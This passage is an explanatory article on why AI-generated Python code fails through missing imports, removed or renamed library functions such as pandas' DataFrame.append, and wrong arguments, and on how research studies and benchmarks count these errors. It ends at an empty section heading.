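# Errors in AI-generated Python code: missing imports, outdated library functions and wrong arguments

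## Imports, library versions and function signatures in Python

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write Python programs from a description in ordinary language. Most of those programs use libraries, which are collections of code that other people maintain, such as pandas for tables of data or PyTorch for neural networks. Even when a program's logic is sound, it may fail because it doesn't import a library it uses, calls a function that the maintainers have since renamed or removed, or passes arguments that a function does not accept.

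A model writes code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, and the software running the model picks one. The model's weights, the numbers used in this computation, are fixed after training. They contain no information about library releases after the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data ends. The model also has no information about which libraries are installed on the user's machine unless the user or a tool includes it in the prompt.

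Library functions change over time. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PyTorch. In August 2019, PyTorch deprecated `torch.gels`, a function for least-squares problems, in favour of `torch.lstsq`. In June 2021, it deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Public code from those years therefore contains three names for much the same operation. McDonnell and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that developers eventually upgrade only 22% of outdated uses. Wang and colleagues traced the outdated calls in their own study to the presence of such calls in the training code and to the models' lack of information, when generating code, that the functions were deprecated.

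### Modules, packages and signatures

A module is a file or folder of Python code that another program can load with an `import` statement. A package is a library published for installation, usually on the Python Package Index (PyPI). A module and its package can have different names. For example, `import sklearn` requires the package scikit-learn. "Package" also has an older meaning in Python, which Python Wiki's *Python terminology* defines as a module that contains other modules. Research on package names that models invent uses the installation sense.

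An import statement binds a name, making it usable in the file. `import pandas as pd` binds `pd`, the customary short form, and leaves the name `pandas` undefined. In an example from *Modules*, a chapter of the official Python tutorial, `from fibo import fib` makes the function `fib` available but leaves `fibo` itself undefined. A file can therefore import from the right library and still lack the name that a later line uses.

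A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, classes and methods it offers to other programs. Programmers also call any single one of these "an API". A function's signature is its name and its parameters, including their order and defaults. For example, the pandas documentation lists the signature `DataFrame.append(other, ignore_index=False, verify_integrity=False, sort=False)`. A DataFrame is the pandas object for a table, and this method returned a new table with the rows of `other` added at the end. The caller had to supply only `other`, because the remaining parameters had defaults.

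Pandas' *What's new in 1.4.0 (January 22, 2022)* (2022) lists the same method, `append`, as a deprecated API, which still worked but printed a warning on each call that advised users to switch to `pandas.concat`. Pandas' *What's new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* (2023) lists it as a removed API, one that existed in an earlier version but fails in the installed one.

### From fault to exception

Python checks very little before it runs a program. The parser rejects a file with a `SyntaxError` if the grammar is wrong, but it does not check whether the names in the file refer to anything. According to Python's *Execution model*, the interpreter waits until run time to look up a name that a function uses but does not define. It searches the function's own variables, then those of any enclosing function, then the names in the module that contains the code, and finally Python's built-in names, and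 it raises a `NameError` if it finds no match. A function with a missing import therefore loads normally and fails on the first call that reaches the faulty line. Python also looks up methods and matches arguments to parameters only when it executes the call.

Python raises an exception, such as `NameError`, when an operation fails. If the program does not handle the exception, the interpreter stops and prints a traceback, which lists the lines that led to the failure. The last line gives the exception's type and a message. Python's *Built-in Exceptions* defines the types, and errors in library use fall roughly into them as follows. The examples assume pandas 2.0 or later.

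| Fault | Example | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Missing import | `pd.DataFrame(...)` in a file without `import pandas as pd` | `NameError` |
| Package not installed, or non-existent | `import pandas` on a machine without pandas | `ModuleNotFoundError` |
| Wrong import path: no such module | `import pandas.util.testing` | `ModuleNotFoundError` |
| Wrong import path: the module lacks the name | `from pandas.io.json import json_normalize` | `ImportError` |
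| Removed or invented function | `df.append(row)` | `AttributeError` |
| Arguments that the signature does not allow | `df.to_csv(path, line_terminator="\n")` | `TypeError` |
| Argument of the right type with an unacceptable value | `df.to_dict(orient="r")` | `ValueError` |

All the pandas calls in the table except the first two once worked. According to its release notes, pandas 2.0.0 removed the module `pandas.util.testing`, the old location of `json_normalize`, the parameter `line_terminator` (now `lineterminator`) and abbreviated values for `orient`.

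The import style determines which error a missing function causes and when. If a module no longer has a function, `from module import function` raises an `ImportError` at the top of the file, whereas `module.function()` raises an `AttributeError` when that line runs, perhaps much later. `ModuleNotFoundError` is a subclass of `ImportError`, so code that catches `ImportError` also catches `ModuleNotFoundError`.

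The exception type is only a rough guide to the fault. Adding the text `'2'` to the number 2 also raises a `TypeError`, with no library involved, and a misspelt variable raises the same `NameError` as a missing import. Library authors also choose which exceptions their code raises. Since version 2.0, for example, pandas has raised a `NotImplementedError` when code requests an index of 16-bit floating-point numbers, although the fault lies in the argument.

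*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination in code as code that would work if its made-up functions or arguments existed. In practice, the paper counts programs that end in an `AttributeError`, `ImportError`, `TypeError` or `ModuleNotFoundError`. This count excludes missing imports, which raise a `NameError`, but includes both outdated calls such as `df.append` and functions that never existed in any version of any library.

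### Faults that raise nothing

Calling a deprecated API produces at most a warning, and the warning's category determines who sees it. According to Python's *warnings* documentation, `FutureWarning` is meant for an application's end users, and Python shows it by default. `DeprecationWarning` is meant for other developers, and Python hides it by default unless code in `__main__`, the script the user started, triggers it. *PEP 565* introduced this exception because such scripts seldom have their own test suite. The pandas maintainers used `FutureWarning` for `append`. If a library uses `DeprecationWarning` instead, an imported module written by a model can keep calling a deprecated function, and by default the user sees no warning.

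A function can also keep its name but change its behaviour. The pandas method `value_counts` counts how often each value occurs in a column. Before pandas 2.0, the result had the same name as the column, but since then it has been named `count`. If a program counts the values in a column called `animal`, turns the result into a table with `reset_index()` and reads the `animal` column, it gets the counts under pandas 1.5 but the names of the animals under pandas 2.0. The program runs without an error in both versions, so the difference will be noticed only if a person or a test checks the output.

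Some errors stay hidden because the faulty line never runs. A call to an invented function in a branch for rare inputs raises no exception until such an input arrives. A program can also hide the exception. Python's *Errors and Exceptions* explains that when an exception occurs inside a `try` block, Python skips the rest of the block and moves to the matching handler. If that handler is a broad `except Exception` that does nothing, a call to a removed function fails silently.

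### A worked example

The following function adds a row with the total price to the end of a table. Its logic is correct, and with the missing import added at the top, it would have run on any pandas installation in 2021.

```python
def add_total(df):
    total = df["price"].sum()
    row = pd.DataFrame({"item": ["total"], "price": [total]})
    return df.append(row, ignore_index=True)
```

Python accepts the definition, but the first call computes the total and then stops at the third line with `NameError: name 'pd' is not defined`. The caller must have loaded pandas somewhere to create `df`, but this does not prevent the error, because Python looks up `pd` in the module where the function is defined. In a notebook where an earlier cell contains `import pandas as pd`, the same function would not raise this error.

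Calling `append()` on a DataFrame fails in pandas 2.0.0 and later, even with `import pandas as pd` at the top of the file. Built In's *How to Fix AttributeError* explains the resulting error, `'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'append'`. The 2.0.0 release notes list `concat()` as the replacement.

A natural first repair keeps the shape of the old call and changes the name:

```python
    return pd.concat(df, row)
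```

Passing two positional arguments to `pandas.concat` raises a `TypeError`. The pandas 3.0 documentation gives the signature as `concat(objs, *, axis=0, join='outer', ignore_index=False, ...)`. The parameter `objs` takes all the tables together, as a list or another iterable. The bare asterisk after it means that callers must pass every other argument by name, a rule pandas has enforced since 2.0. Python therefore rejects the call before any pandas code processes the tables.

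Older versions of pandas accepted the second argument and raised an error about the first. In *Problem with concatenating two dataframes*, a help thread on python.org, a developer who had made the same mistake got a `TypeError` with the message that the first argument must be an iterable of pandas objects. The reply recommended putting the two tables in a list. Newer versions also raise a `TypeError`, but the message is different, and Python's documentation warns programmers not to rely on the wording of its exception messages.

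The version that works is:

```python
import pandas as pd

def add_total(df):
    total = df["price"].sum()
    row = pd.DataFrame({"item": ["total"], "price": [total]})
    return pd.concat([df, row], ignore_index=True)
```

Two mistakes in this last line raise no error. The first is leaving out `ignore_index=True`, in which case the new row keeps its own label, 0, and the table ends up with two rows labelled 0. The second is passing a Series, the pandas object for a single column or row, as `row`. The old `append` also accepted a Series, and many programs passed one, but `pd.concat([df, row], ignore_index=True)` stacks the values of the Series in a new column and fills the gaps with missing values. The pandas documentation shows the right form, which first converts the Series into a one-row table with `row.to_frame().T`. A programmer or model that only swaps the function name and wraps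 the arguments in a list can therefore replace code that stops with an error with code that returns a wrong table and no error.

An unhandled exception ends the program, so each run of `add_total` reveals only one fault. The first run fails on the missing import, the second on the removed method `df.append`, and the third on the wrong arguments in `pd.concat(df, row)`. Someone who runs the code once and fixes the `NameError` by adding the import still has a function that does not work. Type checkers, which examine a file without running it, can report several such faults at once.

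The same effect distorts any count that classifies each failed program by the exception it raised. Such a count records `add_total` only as a missing import, so it understates faults that tend to come later in a program, like removed functions and wrong arguments. It also makes failures from missing imports look easier to fix than they are, because `add_total` would still fail after a tool added the import.

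### How benchmarks judge code

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. In most code benchmarks, each task pairs a plain-language description with test cases. A script prompts the model for a program, runs it and checks the results. A test for `add_total` might pass in a table of two items and check that the result has three rows, labelled 0 to 2, with the correct sum in the last. That test would catch the three exceptions above and both near misses.

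The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves with a single attempt at each. Miranda-Pena and colleagues also report an execution rate, which measures how often the code runs to the end, whether or not the answer is right. When programs run but fail their tests, these two scores alone cannot distinguish ordinary logic errors from silent library faults.

Only tasks that require libraries can expose library errors, so Miranda-Pena and colleagues chose the benchmarks DS-1000 (1,000 problems over 7 libraries), ODEX (945 problems over 79) and BigCodeBench (1,140 problems over 139). Test results also depend on the library versions installed on the test machine. With its import added, the original `add_total` passes under pandas 1.3 and fails under pandas 2.0.

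## How often each kind of error occurs

Published figures for API misuse, meaning calling the wrong function or passing the wrong arguments, range from zero to more than 20%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers count.

Some researchers read failed benchmark answers and label the faults by hand. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, sorted 333 failed programs into ten types of bug, which took about 108 hours. Hand labellers can recognise faults that raise no exception, but they often disagree about labels.

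Other researchers run the tests and count the exceptions with a script. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) counted more than 25,000 errors this way in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*. A script can process any number of failures, but it records only the exception, not the fault that caused it.

A third group of studies collects errors that developers reported in real projects. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) is one example. Its data doesn't include generated code that worked, so it can't be used to estimate what share of generated code has errors.

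### One set of faults, several percentages

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 60 pass their tests. Of the 40 that fail, 10 lack an import and also call a removed function, like `add_total` in the previous section. Another 10 only call a removed function, and 20 have a logic error. The 40 failed programs therefore contain 50 faults.

Suppose also that each program has five tests. A missing import or a removed function stops the program in all five, while a logic error gives a wrong result in only two. In total, 140 tests then fail.

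| Fault | Share of all 100 programs | Share of 40 failed programs | Share of 50 faults | Share of 40 first exceptions | Share of 140 failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 10% | 25% | 20% | 25% | 36% |
| Removed function | 20% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 36% |
| Logic error | 20% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 29% |

Removed functions account for between 20% and 50%, depending on the column, although every column covers the same programs. Logic errors rank first in the count of first exceptions but last in the count of failed tests, because a program that crashes usually fails every test. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, observed this in 557 wrong answers to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises, where most programs that used an undefined name failed all their tests.

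Tambon and colleagues gave 9.57% for "Hallucinated Object", their label for code that uses something undefined. Their ten percentages add up to 100 even though 38% of the programs had more than one label, so each figure is a share of labels rather than programs. About 14% of the 333 failed programs had the "Hallucinated Object" label.

*What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports each kind of error as a percentage of all programs, including the correct ones. Import errors affected 10.4% of the programs that Meta's Llama-3 wrote for an extended version of HumanEval. Because 48.2% of its programs failed, import errors caused about 22% of the failures.

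Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, annotated 3,209 wrong choices of method and 3,492 wrong uses of parameters in Python and Java code from three models. A collection of misuses like this can show how they divide into types, but calculating a rate would also require the number of correct calls.

### Errors that developers reported

Tufano and colleagues searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for commits (saved changes to a project's code) with messages that attributed the problem being fixed to an AI tool, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". The search returned 914 candidates. The researchers read them all and kept 230, discarding the rest as false matches, duplicates or commits that were no longer accessible.

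They also read 299 conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared on GitHub, choosing ones in which a reply contained an apology or a phrase such as "You're right!". In these they found 453 exchanges about a mistake in generated code. They then interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers and marked 185 passages about specific problems. From all this material they built a list of 87 issue types. The following types concern libraries and names.

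| Issue type | Commits | Conversations | Interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existing function or attribute | 15 | 47 | 6 | 68 |
| Wrong API used | 8 | 23 | 5 | 36 |
| Wrong parameters | 16 | 12 | 4 | 32 |
| Missing import | 4 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong library version or incompatible dependency | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Incorrect import or namespace | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Tufano and colleagues counted 94 name and interface errors, a group made up of non-existing functions, missing imports and incorrect imports. The total for non-existing functions is 69 in their text and 68 in their chart. The category "wrong API used" covers functions that exist but don't suit the task. "Wrong parameters" includes calls that run without raising an exception. In one conversation, the generated code called `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect the Caps Lock key, but in that library 20 stood for the letter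 T.

Missing imports made up about 2% of the 868 commits, exchanges and passages, and nonexistent functions about 8%. Faults in what the program does, such as an unsuitable algorithm or a forgotten special case, were the largest category at 38.8%.

Wrong parameters appear in 7% of the commits but in under 3% of the exchanges, while non-existent functions appear in 6.5% of the commits and 10% of the exchanges. One explanation is that calling a non-existent function fails on the first run, while the developer is still talking to the model, but a wrong parameter can go unnoticed until the code is part of the project. However, the counts are small, and the commits cover 17 AI tools while the exchanges cover only ChatGPT.

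These numbers are not rates for Python. The projects use many languages, including Go, F# and TypeScript, and in a compiled language the compiler rejects a missing import before the program runs. The study also covers only errors that someone wrote about. A developer who adds a forgotten import has little reason to mention ChatGPT in the commit message, so the figure of 18 is probably too low compared with the counts for errors that took longer to find.

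Tufano and colleagues excluded conversations of more than 19 exchanges. To check this choice, they read 30 of the excluded conversations that contained an apology and found at least one relevant error in 21 of them, but no new types of error. Labelling was a larger source of uncertainty. Two people labelled each commit independently, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same labels for only 40% of the commits that both had labelled. The gap between 36 wrong APIs and 32 wrong parameters therefore means little.

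### Exceptions on real and synthetic tasks

Rahman and colleagues tested how well seven models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, write Python classes, which bundle data with the functions that work on it. Each model received the skeleton of a class, with its signatures and any documentation, and had to fill in the code. The models passed 84–89% of the tests on ClassEval, a benchmark of 100 classes written for testing models, and 25–34% on 400 classes from GitHub projects, half of which came from projects created after March 2025.

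| Exception | ClassEval | Older real projects | Newer real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AssertionError` (wrong result) | 72% | 5% | 18% |
| `AttributeError` | 2% | 49% | 46% |
| `TypeError` | 2% | 22% | 24% |
| `NameError` | 14% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| `ImportError` | none | none | below 0.1% |

The percentages are rounded shares of the errors in failed tests. On ClassEval, few tests failed, so the 14% for `NameError` corresponds to only about 2% of all tests. On the real classes, `AttributeError` alone caused roughly a third of all tests to fail.

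That third is not the rate of calls to removed or invented library functions. The models saw only the skeleton, without the rest of the project, so an `AttributeError` can also mean that a model guessed wrongly about an object defined in another file, or that the class it wrote lacked an attribute the tests expected. Rahman and colleagues checked whether classes with many links to other code explained the gap between real and synthetic tasks, but the gap was almost as large for classes with few links. They could not rule out an effect of the missing project context, because no model received it.

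A program called Pynguin generated the tests automatically, and on the real classes they ran an average of only 58.7% of the branches (alternative paths through the code). A wrong call on a branch they didn't run would not appear in the table.

It is unclear why `NameError` almost never occurred on real classes. Rahman and colleagues suggest that surrounding project code helps models find the right names, but the prompts contained no such code. `NameError` would be just as rare if the files in which the classes ran already had the necessary imports, so its rarity is weak evidence that models include the imports their code needs.

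### The benchmark studies of 2024

In 2024, several groups classified failed benchmark answers by hand. Tambon and colleagues used CoderEval, a set of 230 Python functions from open-source projects, and kept only functions that did not depend on the rest of the project they came from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, used all 230 functions and recorded every conflict between the generated code and the task, general knowledge or the project. Chen, Yu and colleagues, in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, gave GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, 2,268 short exercises in Python and Java.

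| Study | What the shares are shares of | Categories closest to library errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | Labels on failed programs | Hallucinated Object 9.57%, Wrong Attribute 8.55%, Wrong Input Type 5.91% |
| Dou and colleagues | All programs, for each model and benchmark | API Misuse 0–7.8%, Library Import Error 0–10.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | All hallucinations found | API Knowledge Conflicts 20.41%, Dependency Conflicts 11.26%, Library Knowledge Conflicts 2.68% |
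| Chen and colleagues | All mistakes other than syntax errors | API Misuse Error 10.80% |

The studies' categories differ as much as their denominators. Zhang and colleagues' "API knowledge conflicts" include calls with non-existent parameters, such as `datetime.timedelta(year=1)`, but also outdated calls, missing checks before a call and poor exception handling. Their "dependency conflicts" are undefined or unimported names, many of which belong to the project rather than a library. Chen and colleagues counted the use of Python's built-in `round` where the task required rounding up. Dou and colleagues counted an attempt to sort a tuple, a built-in type that has no `sort` method.

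Dou and colleagues recorded "Incorrect Argument" for 37.7% of the programs that the open model StarCoder-2 wrote for one benchmark. The label means that the model defined its own function with the wrong inputs for the task, so the figure doesn't measure wrong arguments in calls to library functions.

Of the faults that Dou and colleagues labeled API misuse, 50% raised a `TypeError`, 26.9% a `ValueError` and 20.9% an `AttributeError`. In Rahman and colleagues' tests on real classes, `AttributeError` was about twice as common as `TypeError`.

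### Why the rankings differ

Error rates depend most on the choice of tasks. Dou and colleagues avoided benchmarks built from popular libraries, because models may have seen that code in training, and found API misuse in less than 8% of programs. On benchmarks that require libraries, Miranda-Pena and colleagues found non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of answers, depending on the model and the benchmark.

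Error rates should also depend on the age of the libraries, but these studies provide little evidence of this because their labels do not separate calls to young libraries from calls to old ones. Zhang and colleagues name library updates after training as a cause of errors, but they count outdated calls within a broad API category. Exercises that need only built-in functions are unlikely to reveal outdated calls, since those functions seldom change. Import errors in code for LangChain and AutoGen, two fast-changing libraries for building AI applications, are a better test, and the next section covers them.

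The counts also depend on the prompts. Dou and colleagues removed information about imports from their prompts, so the models had to work out which libraries to import. If a benchmark provides the import lines, it can't measure whether a model would have written them. Adding material to the prompt can reduce one kind of error but increase another. Rahman and colleagues added two similar classes from other projects to prompts with incomplete documentation. For the three models whose errors changed most clearly, `AttributeError` fell from 639 cases to 579, while `ImportError` rose from 2 to 7. The researchers attribute the increase to the models copying code and its dependencies from the examples.

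Newer and larger models made fewer library errors on easy tasks. In the study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 gave only 18 wrong answers on HumanEval, and none of the errors was in a function call. GPT-3.5 and the four older or smaller models sometimes chose wrong functions or arguments. The advantage was less consistent on hard problems. On the benchmark that included programming contests, Dou and colleagues found import errors in 2.5% of Claude-3's programs, but in at most 0.5% of those by each of the four open models. The open models solved far fewer of these problems, and the researchers labelled each program by its first fault.

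### The trend from 2023 to 2026

Syntax errors have become rare in tests on Python. They made up 6.11% of the labels that Tambon and colleagues gave to programs from Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, models released before 2023. In 2024, Dou and colleagues found that syntax errors were the smallest of their three main categories. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues found none among the errors of their seven models, though their tasks differed from Tambon's. Developers still report such errors. Tufano and colleagues counted more than 80 syntax and type errors, though across many languages.

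There is no comparable series for library errors. None of these researchers tested models from 2023 and models from 2026 on the same tasks with the same labels. Tufano and colleagues pooled reports from almost four years. Even a yearly breakdown would not show whether the code had improved, because the number of people using AI tools also grew during that time. The newest model Rahman and colleagues tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Their results show that wrong attributes and wrong types were still the main exceptions on real classes at that time, but do not cover the models of late 2026.

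An error's share of failures is a poor measure of progress because it can rise even as the error becomes less common. Suppose the model in the invented example improves, so that only 10 of its 100 programs fail, 6 of them because of a removed function. Removed functions now affect 6% of all programs instead of 20%, but their share of failures has risen from 50% to 60%.

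## Missing imports and wrong import paths

A model can write `pd.DataFrame` in a file that never imports pandas, because no step of the generation process checks whether names are defined. In code that handles tables, `pd.` is a likely continuation even without the import line. Python files conventionally begin with their imports, so a model usually writes the imports before the code that needs them. If it writes its answer in a single pass and later uses another library, it cannot go back and add an import at the top. Python allows imports inside functions, but programmers rarely put them there.

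Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, recorded a typical case. A HumanEval task asked for the sum and the product of a list of numbers. The prompt supplied the function's header and one import line, for type names, and the model continued:

```python
    return sum(numbers), functools.reduce(lambda x, y: x * y, numbers, 1)
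```

The calculation is correct, and `functools` is part of Python's standard library, which comes with every installation. The program still stopped with `NameError: name 'functools' is not defined`.

### Undefined names in 2023

In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used Pyflakes, a program that finds errors in Python files without running them, to measure how often this happens. They tested CodeGen, a family of open models, on 100,000 functions from GitHub repositories created after the models' training data ended. Each prompt contained the file from its first line to the end of the function's docstring (the description under its header), and the model wrote the function's body. The researchers ran Pyflakes on the prompt alone and then on the prompt with the completion, and attributed any error that appeared only in the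 second check to the model. They generated a million completions for each model and setting.

One of those settings was the sampling temperature. At a higher temperature, the software picks unlikely tokens more often.

| Model size (parameters) | Temperature | Completions with an undefined name | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.4 | 4.47% | 12.6% |
| 2 billion | 0.2 | 4.21% | 25.1% |
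| 2 billion | 0.4 | 4.36% | 23.7% |
| 2 billion | 0.6 | 4.71% | 21.3% |
| 2 billion | 0.8 | 5.38% | 17.6% |
| 6 billion | 0.4 | 4.37% | 26.5% |
| 16 billion | 0.4 | 4.32% | 31.8% |

The largest model solved two and a half times as many HumanEval tasks as the smallest but used undefined names almost as often. Ding and colleagues found that the larger models produced fewer undefined variables but more calls to undefined functions. Temperature had a clearer effect, but even at 0.2, where a model rarely picks an unlikely token, 4.2% of completions contained an undefined name, so random sampling did not cause most of these errors.

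The figures are a rough upper limit for missing imports, because Pyflakes reports a misspelt variable in the same way. The model might also have defined some of the undefined functions later in the file if it had kept writing. One of the paper's examples looks like a missing import. The completion called `F.softmax(x)`, where `F` is the usual short name for `torch.nn.functional`, but the file imported `torch` and not `torch.nn.functional`. The completion could have used the softmax layer already in the class, `self.softmax`.

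CodeGen dates from 2022, and its models were far weaker than those of 2026, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

### Possible causes

There are three common explanations for missing imports, and the evidence for each is incomplete.

One possible cause of missing imports is that many prompts, including those used by Ding and colleagues and those in HumanEval, ask only for the body of a function. The import block is already complete when the model starts, so the model can add an import only inside the function. This explains the `functools` and `F.softmax` errors well, but it can't be the only cause. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked models for complete programs, and 54 of 100 files still lacked a needed import. None of these researchers gave a model the same task in both forms, so the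 size of the effect is unknown.

Another explanation is that the model writes the import block before the code that uses it and so has to guess what it will need. If so, models should forget some imports and add others they never use. Majdoub and colleagues found both errors in a second test, where 300 programs by GPT-5 contained 29 missing and 27 unused imports. But a model that simply reproduces the usual import lines for a kind of program would also produce unused imports. The explanation remains a hypothesis until someone tests it directly by having the same model write the body first and the imports afterwards.

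The third explanation is that models learn to omit imports from their training data. Forum answers and documentation often show code without its import lines, and notebook cells rely on imports in earlier cells. A model trained on such fragments could learn that `pd` often appears without `import pandas as pd`. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because testing it would require training models with and without the fragments.

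The closest evidence concerns the prompt rather than the training data. In Ding and colleagues' study, 26% of completions added an undefined name when the prompt already contained one, against about 3% for other prompts. This suggests that models imitate the code in their prompts. However, some of the difference may come from files that get names from elsewhere in ways Pyflakes cannot detect, because it would flag correct code in both the prompt and the completion. In any case, 74% of the completions with an undefined name followed a prompt that had none.

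### BigCodeBench's calibrated score

Models also leave out imports that the prompt has already given them. Inspect Evals' *BigCodeBench*, an independent implementation of the benchmark, reproduces one of its prompts, which begins with `import random`, `import statistics` and a constant for the age range, followed by the header and description of a function that calculates average ages. A chat model may answer with the complete function but without the lines above it. That answer works if a person pastes it under the existing imports, but fails with a `NameError` if a script runs it alone.

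According to Hugging Face's *BigCodeBench* (2024), the post announcing the benchmark, models like GPT-4 sometimes left out essential imports, a behaviour that users called "model laziness". The benchmark's developers therefore introduced a "calibrated" pass@1, which adds missing import statements and constants before the tests run. EvalScope, another tool that runs the benchmark, does this by putting the prompt's opening code before the model's answer. BigCodeBench's official leaderboard ranks models by the calibrated score.

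It is hard to say how many points calibration adds. Hugging Face reports only calibrated scores, such as 61.1% for GPT-4o when it continues the code in the prompt and 51.1% when it works from a shorter description. Inspect Evals adds a prompt instruction to include the import statements. In a run with a slightly different instruction, GPT-4o-mini scored 55.4%, compared with 57.4% on the official leaderboard. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because it may also reflect differences in prompts and installed library versions.

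Calibration restores only what the prompt contained. BigCodeBench lets models choose their own functions, so a model may use a library that the prompt doesn't import. An answer that omits this import fails under both scores, but one that omits an import the prompt supplied can still pass under the calibrated score. A high leaderboard rank is therefore weak evidence that a model writes complete files.

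### Repairing a missing import automatically

Wen and colleagues ran 14 models ten times each on HumanEval and collected 12,837 errors, of which 2,916 were `NameError`s. Some came from missing imports. Others occurred because the model called a function by the wrong name or returned no code at all. The researchers then built LlmFix, a tool that repairs code by fixed rules, without using a language model. Its import step works as follows:

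1. LlmFix runs the generated program against the tests.
2. If the program raises a `NameError`, LlmFix reads the missing name from the error message.
3. It looks the name up in a small table of modules that models often use without importing, mostly from the standard library, and the functions and variables in them.
4. If the table contains the name, LlmFix adds the matching import at the top of the program.

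In one HumanEval task, a model's code used `hashlib`, the standard library's module for computing checksums, without importing it. LlmFix added `import hashlib`, and the program passed all its tests.

LlmFix also corrects indentation and removes unfinished functions at the end of an answer. When Wen and colleagues switched off the import step to measure its effect, GPT-3.5-turbo's pass@1 fell from 72.6% to 62.8% on HumanEval, but only from 72.2% to 71.0% on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

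Looking up names in a table fails when a name has several meanings. Both `datetime.now()` and `datetime.datetime.now()` are valid Python, but they need different imports:

| Code in the program | Import it needs |
|---|---|
| `datetime.now()` | `from datetime import datetime` |
| `datetime.datetime.now()` | `import datetime` |

Without an import, both lines produce the same message, `name 'datetime' is not defined`. Adding the import from a table that lists one per name repairs one line and makes the other raise an `AttributeError`. `sqrt` is a subtler case because several modules define it. Given −1, `math.sqrt` raises a `ValueError`, `cmath.sqrt` returns an imaginary number, and NumPy's `sqrt` returns "not a number" with a warning. The wrong import can therefore change the program's behaviour instead of repairing it.

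Aliases cause a similar problem. If a program uses `np.array` without importing NumPy, the error message mentions only `np`, so a table of module names has no matching entry. Adding common aliases like `np` and `pd` to the table would solve most such cases. But `F` usually means `torch.nn.functional` in PyTorch code and `pyspark.sql.functions` in code for Spark, a system for processing large datasets. A repair tool would have to look at the rest of the program, such as the function called on `F`, to choose correctly.

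The import step can't fix a `NameError` that has another cause. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the model defined a function `is_prime` and then called `isPrime`. The step also misses a forgotten import if Python has a built-in function of the same name, because no `NameError` occurs. If a program needs NumPy's `sum` but doesn't import it, Python uses its own `sum`, which returns a total for each column of a two-dimensional array instead of a single total.

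A program often still fails for another reason after a successful repair. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) tested a method that steers models away from undefined names while they write. On BigCodeBench, the share of answers without a `NameError` rose from 92.7% to 96.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but pass@1 rose only from 20.2% to 20.8%. For a 15-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 95.0% to 98.0% and pass@1 from 30.6% to 31.6%.

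### Imports for fast-changing frameworks

LlmFix's import step does not fix wrong import paths, because they do not raise a `NameError`. Wrong paths are common in code for LangChain, whose developers often move classes between modules.

Majdoub and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, through ChatGPT, for a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF file. The model chose suitable classes that all exist, but three of its import lines did not work with the current version of LangChain. One was `from langchain.document_loaders import PyPDFLoader`, although `PyPDFLoader` is now in `langchain_community.document_loaders`. The other two, which imported a class for storing documents and a class for answering questions, also used outdated paths. Elsewhere in the file, the model correctly imported from the separate packages `langchain_openai` and `langchain_text_splitters`.

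To measure how common such errors are, the researchers collected about 400 GitHub repositories that used frameworks such as LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, and selected 100 by hand. ChatGPT wrote a task describing what each program does, and two of the researchers checked the wording. Models including Mistral and DeepSeek then wrote the code. Two annotators compared every file with the official documentation. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

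Of the 100 files, 84 contained at least one import error, and the total was 228.

| Error | Errors | Files affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong import path | 93 | 81 | `ChatOpenAI` imported from `langchain.chat_models` instead of `langchain_openai` |
| Missing import | 79 | 54 | AutoGen used without `import autogen` |
| Invented import | 28 | 25 | `from openai import OpenAIGym`, a class that does not exist |
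| Deprecated import | 17 | 17 | `import openai` where the current library expects `from openai import OpenAI` |
| Unused import | 11 | 9 | `import requests` in a program that never uses it |

Wrong import paths affected 81 files and missing imports affected 54, but only 84 files had any error, so at least 51 had both. A wrong path raises its error first, so a script that records only the first exception would have missed many of the missing imports.

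The categories overlap. `ChatOpenAI` used to be in `langchain.chat_models`, so the annotators could have called that import deprecated instead of wrong. Unused imports make code harder to read but do not stop a program. `import openai` does not fail either, although old-style calls after it may fail.

The 84% rate does not apply to Python code in general, because the researchers chose only repositories that used a few of the fastest-changing libraries. They warn that the results may not hold for more stable ones. The annotators also judged imports against the current documentation, so they counted a path as an error even if it works in an older version that a user still has installed. Missing imports outnumbered incorrect ones in the developer reports that Tufano and colleagues collected, which cover many kinds of software, but wrong paths were more common in Majdoub and colleagues' sample.

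### Repair with documentation

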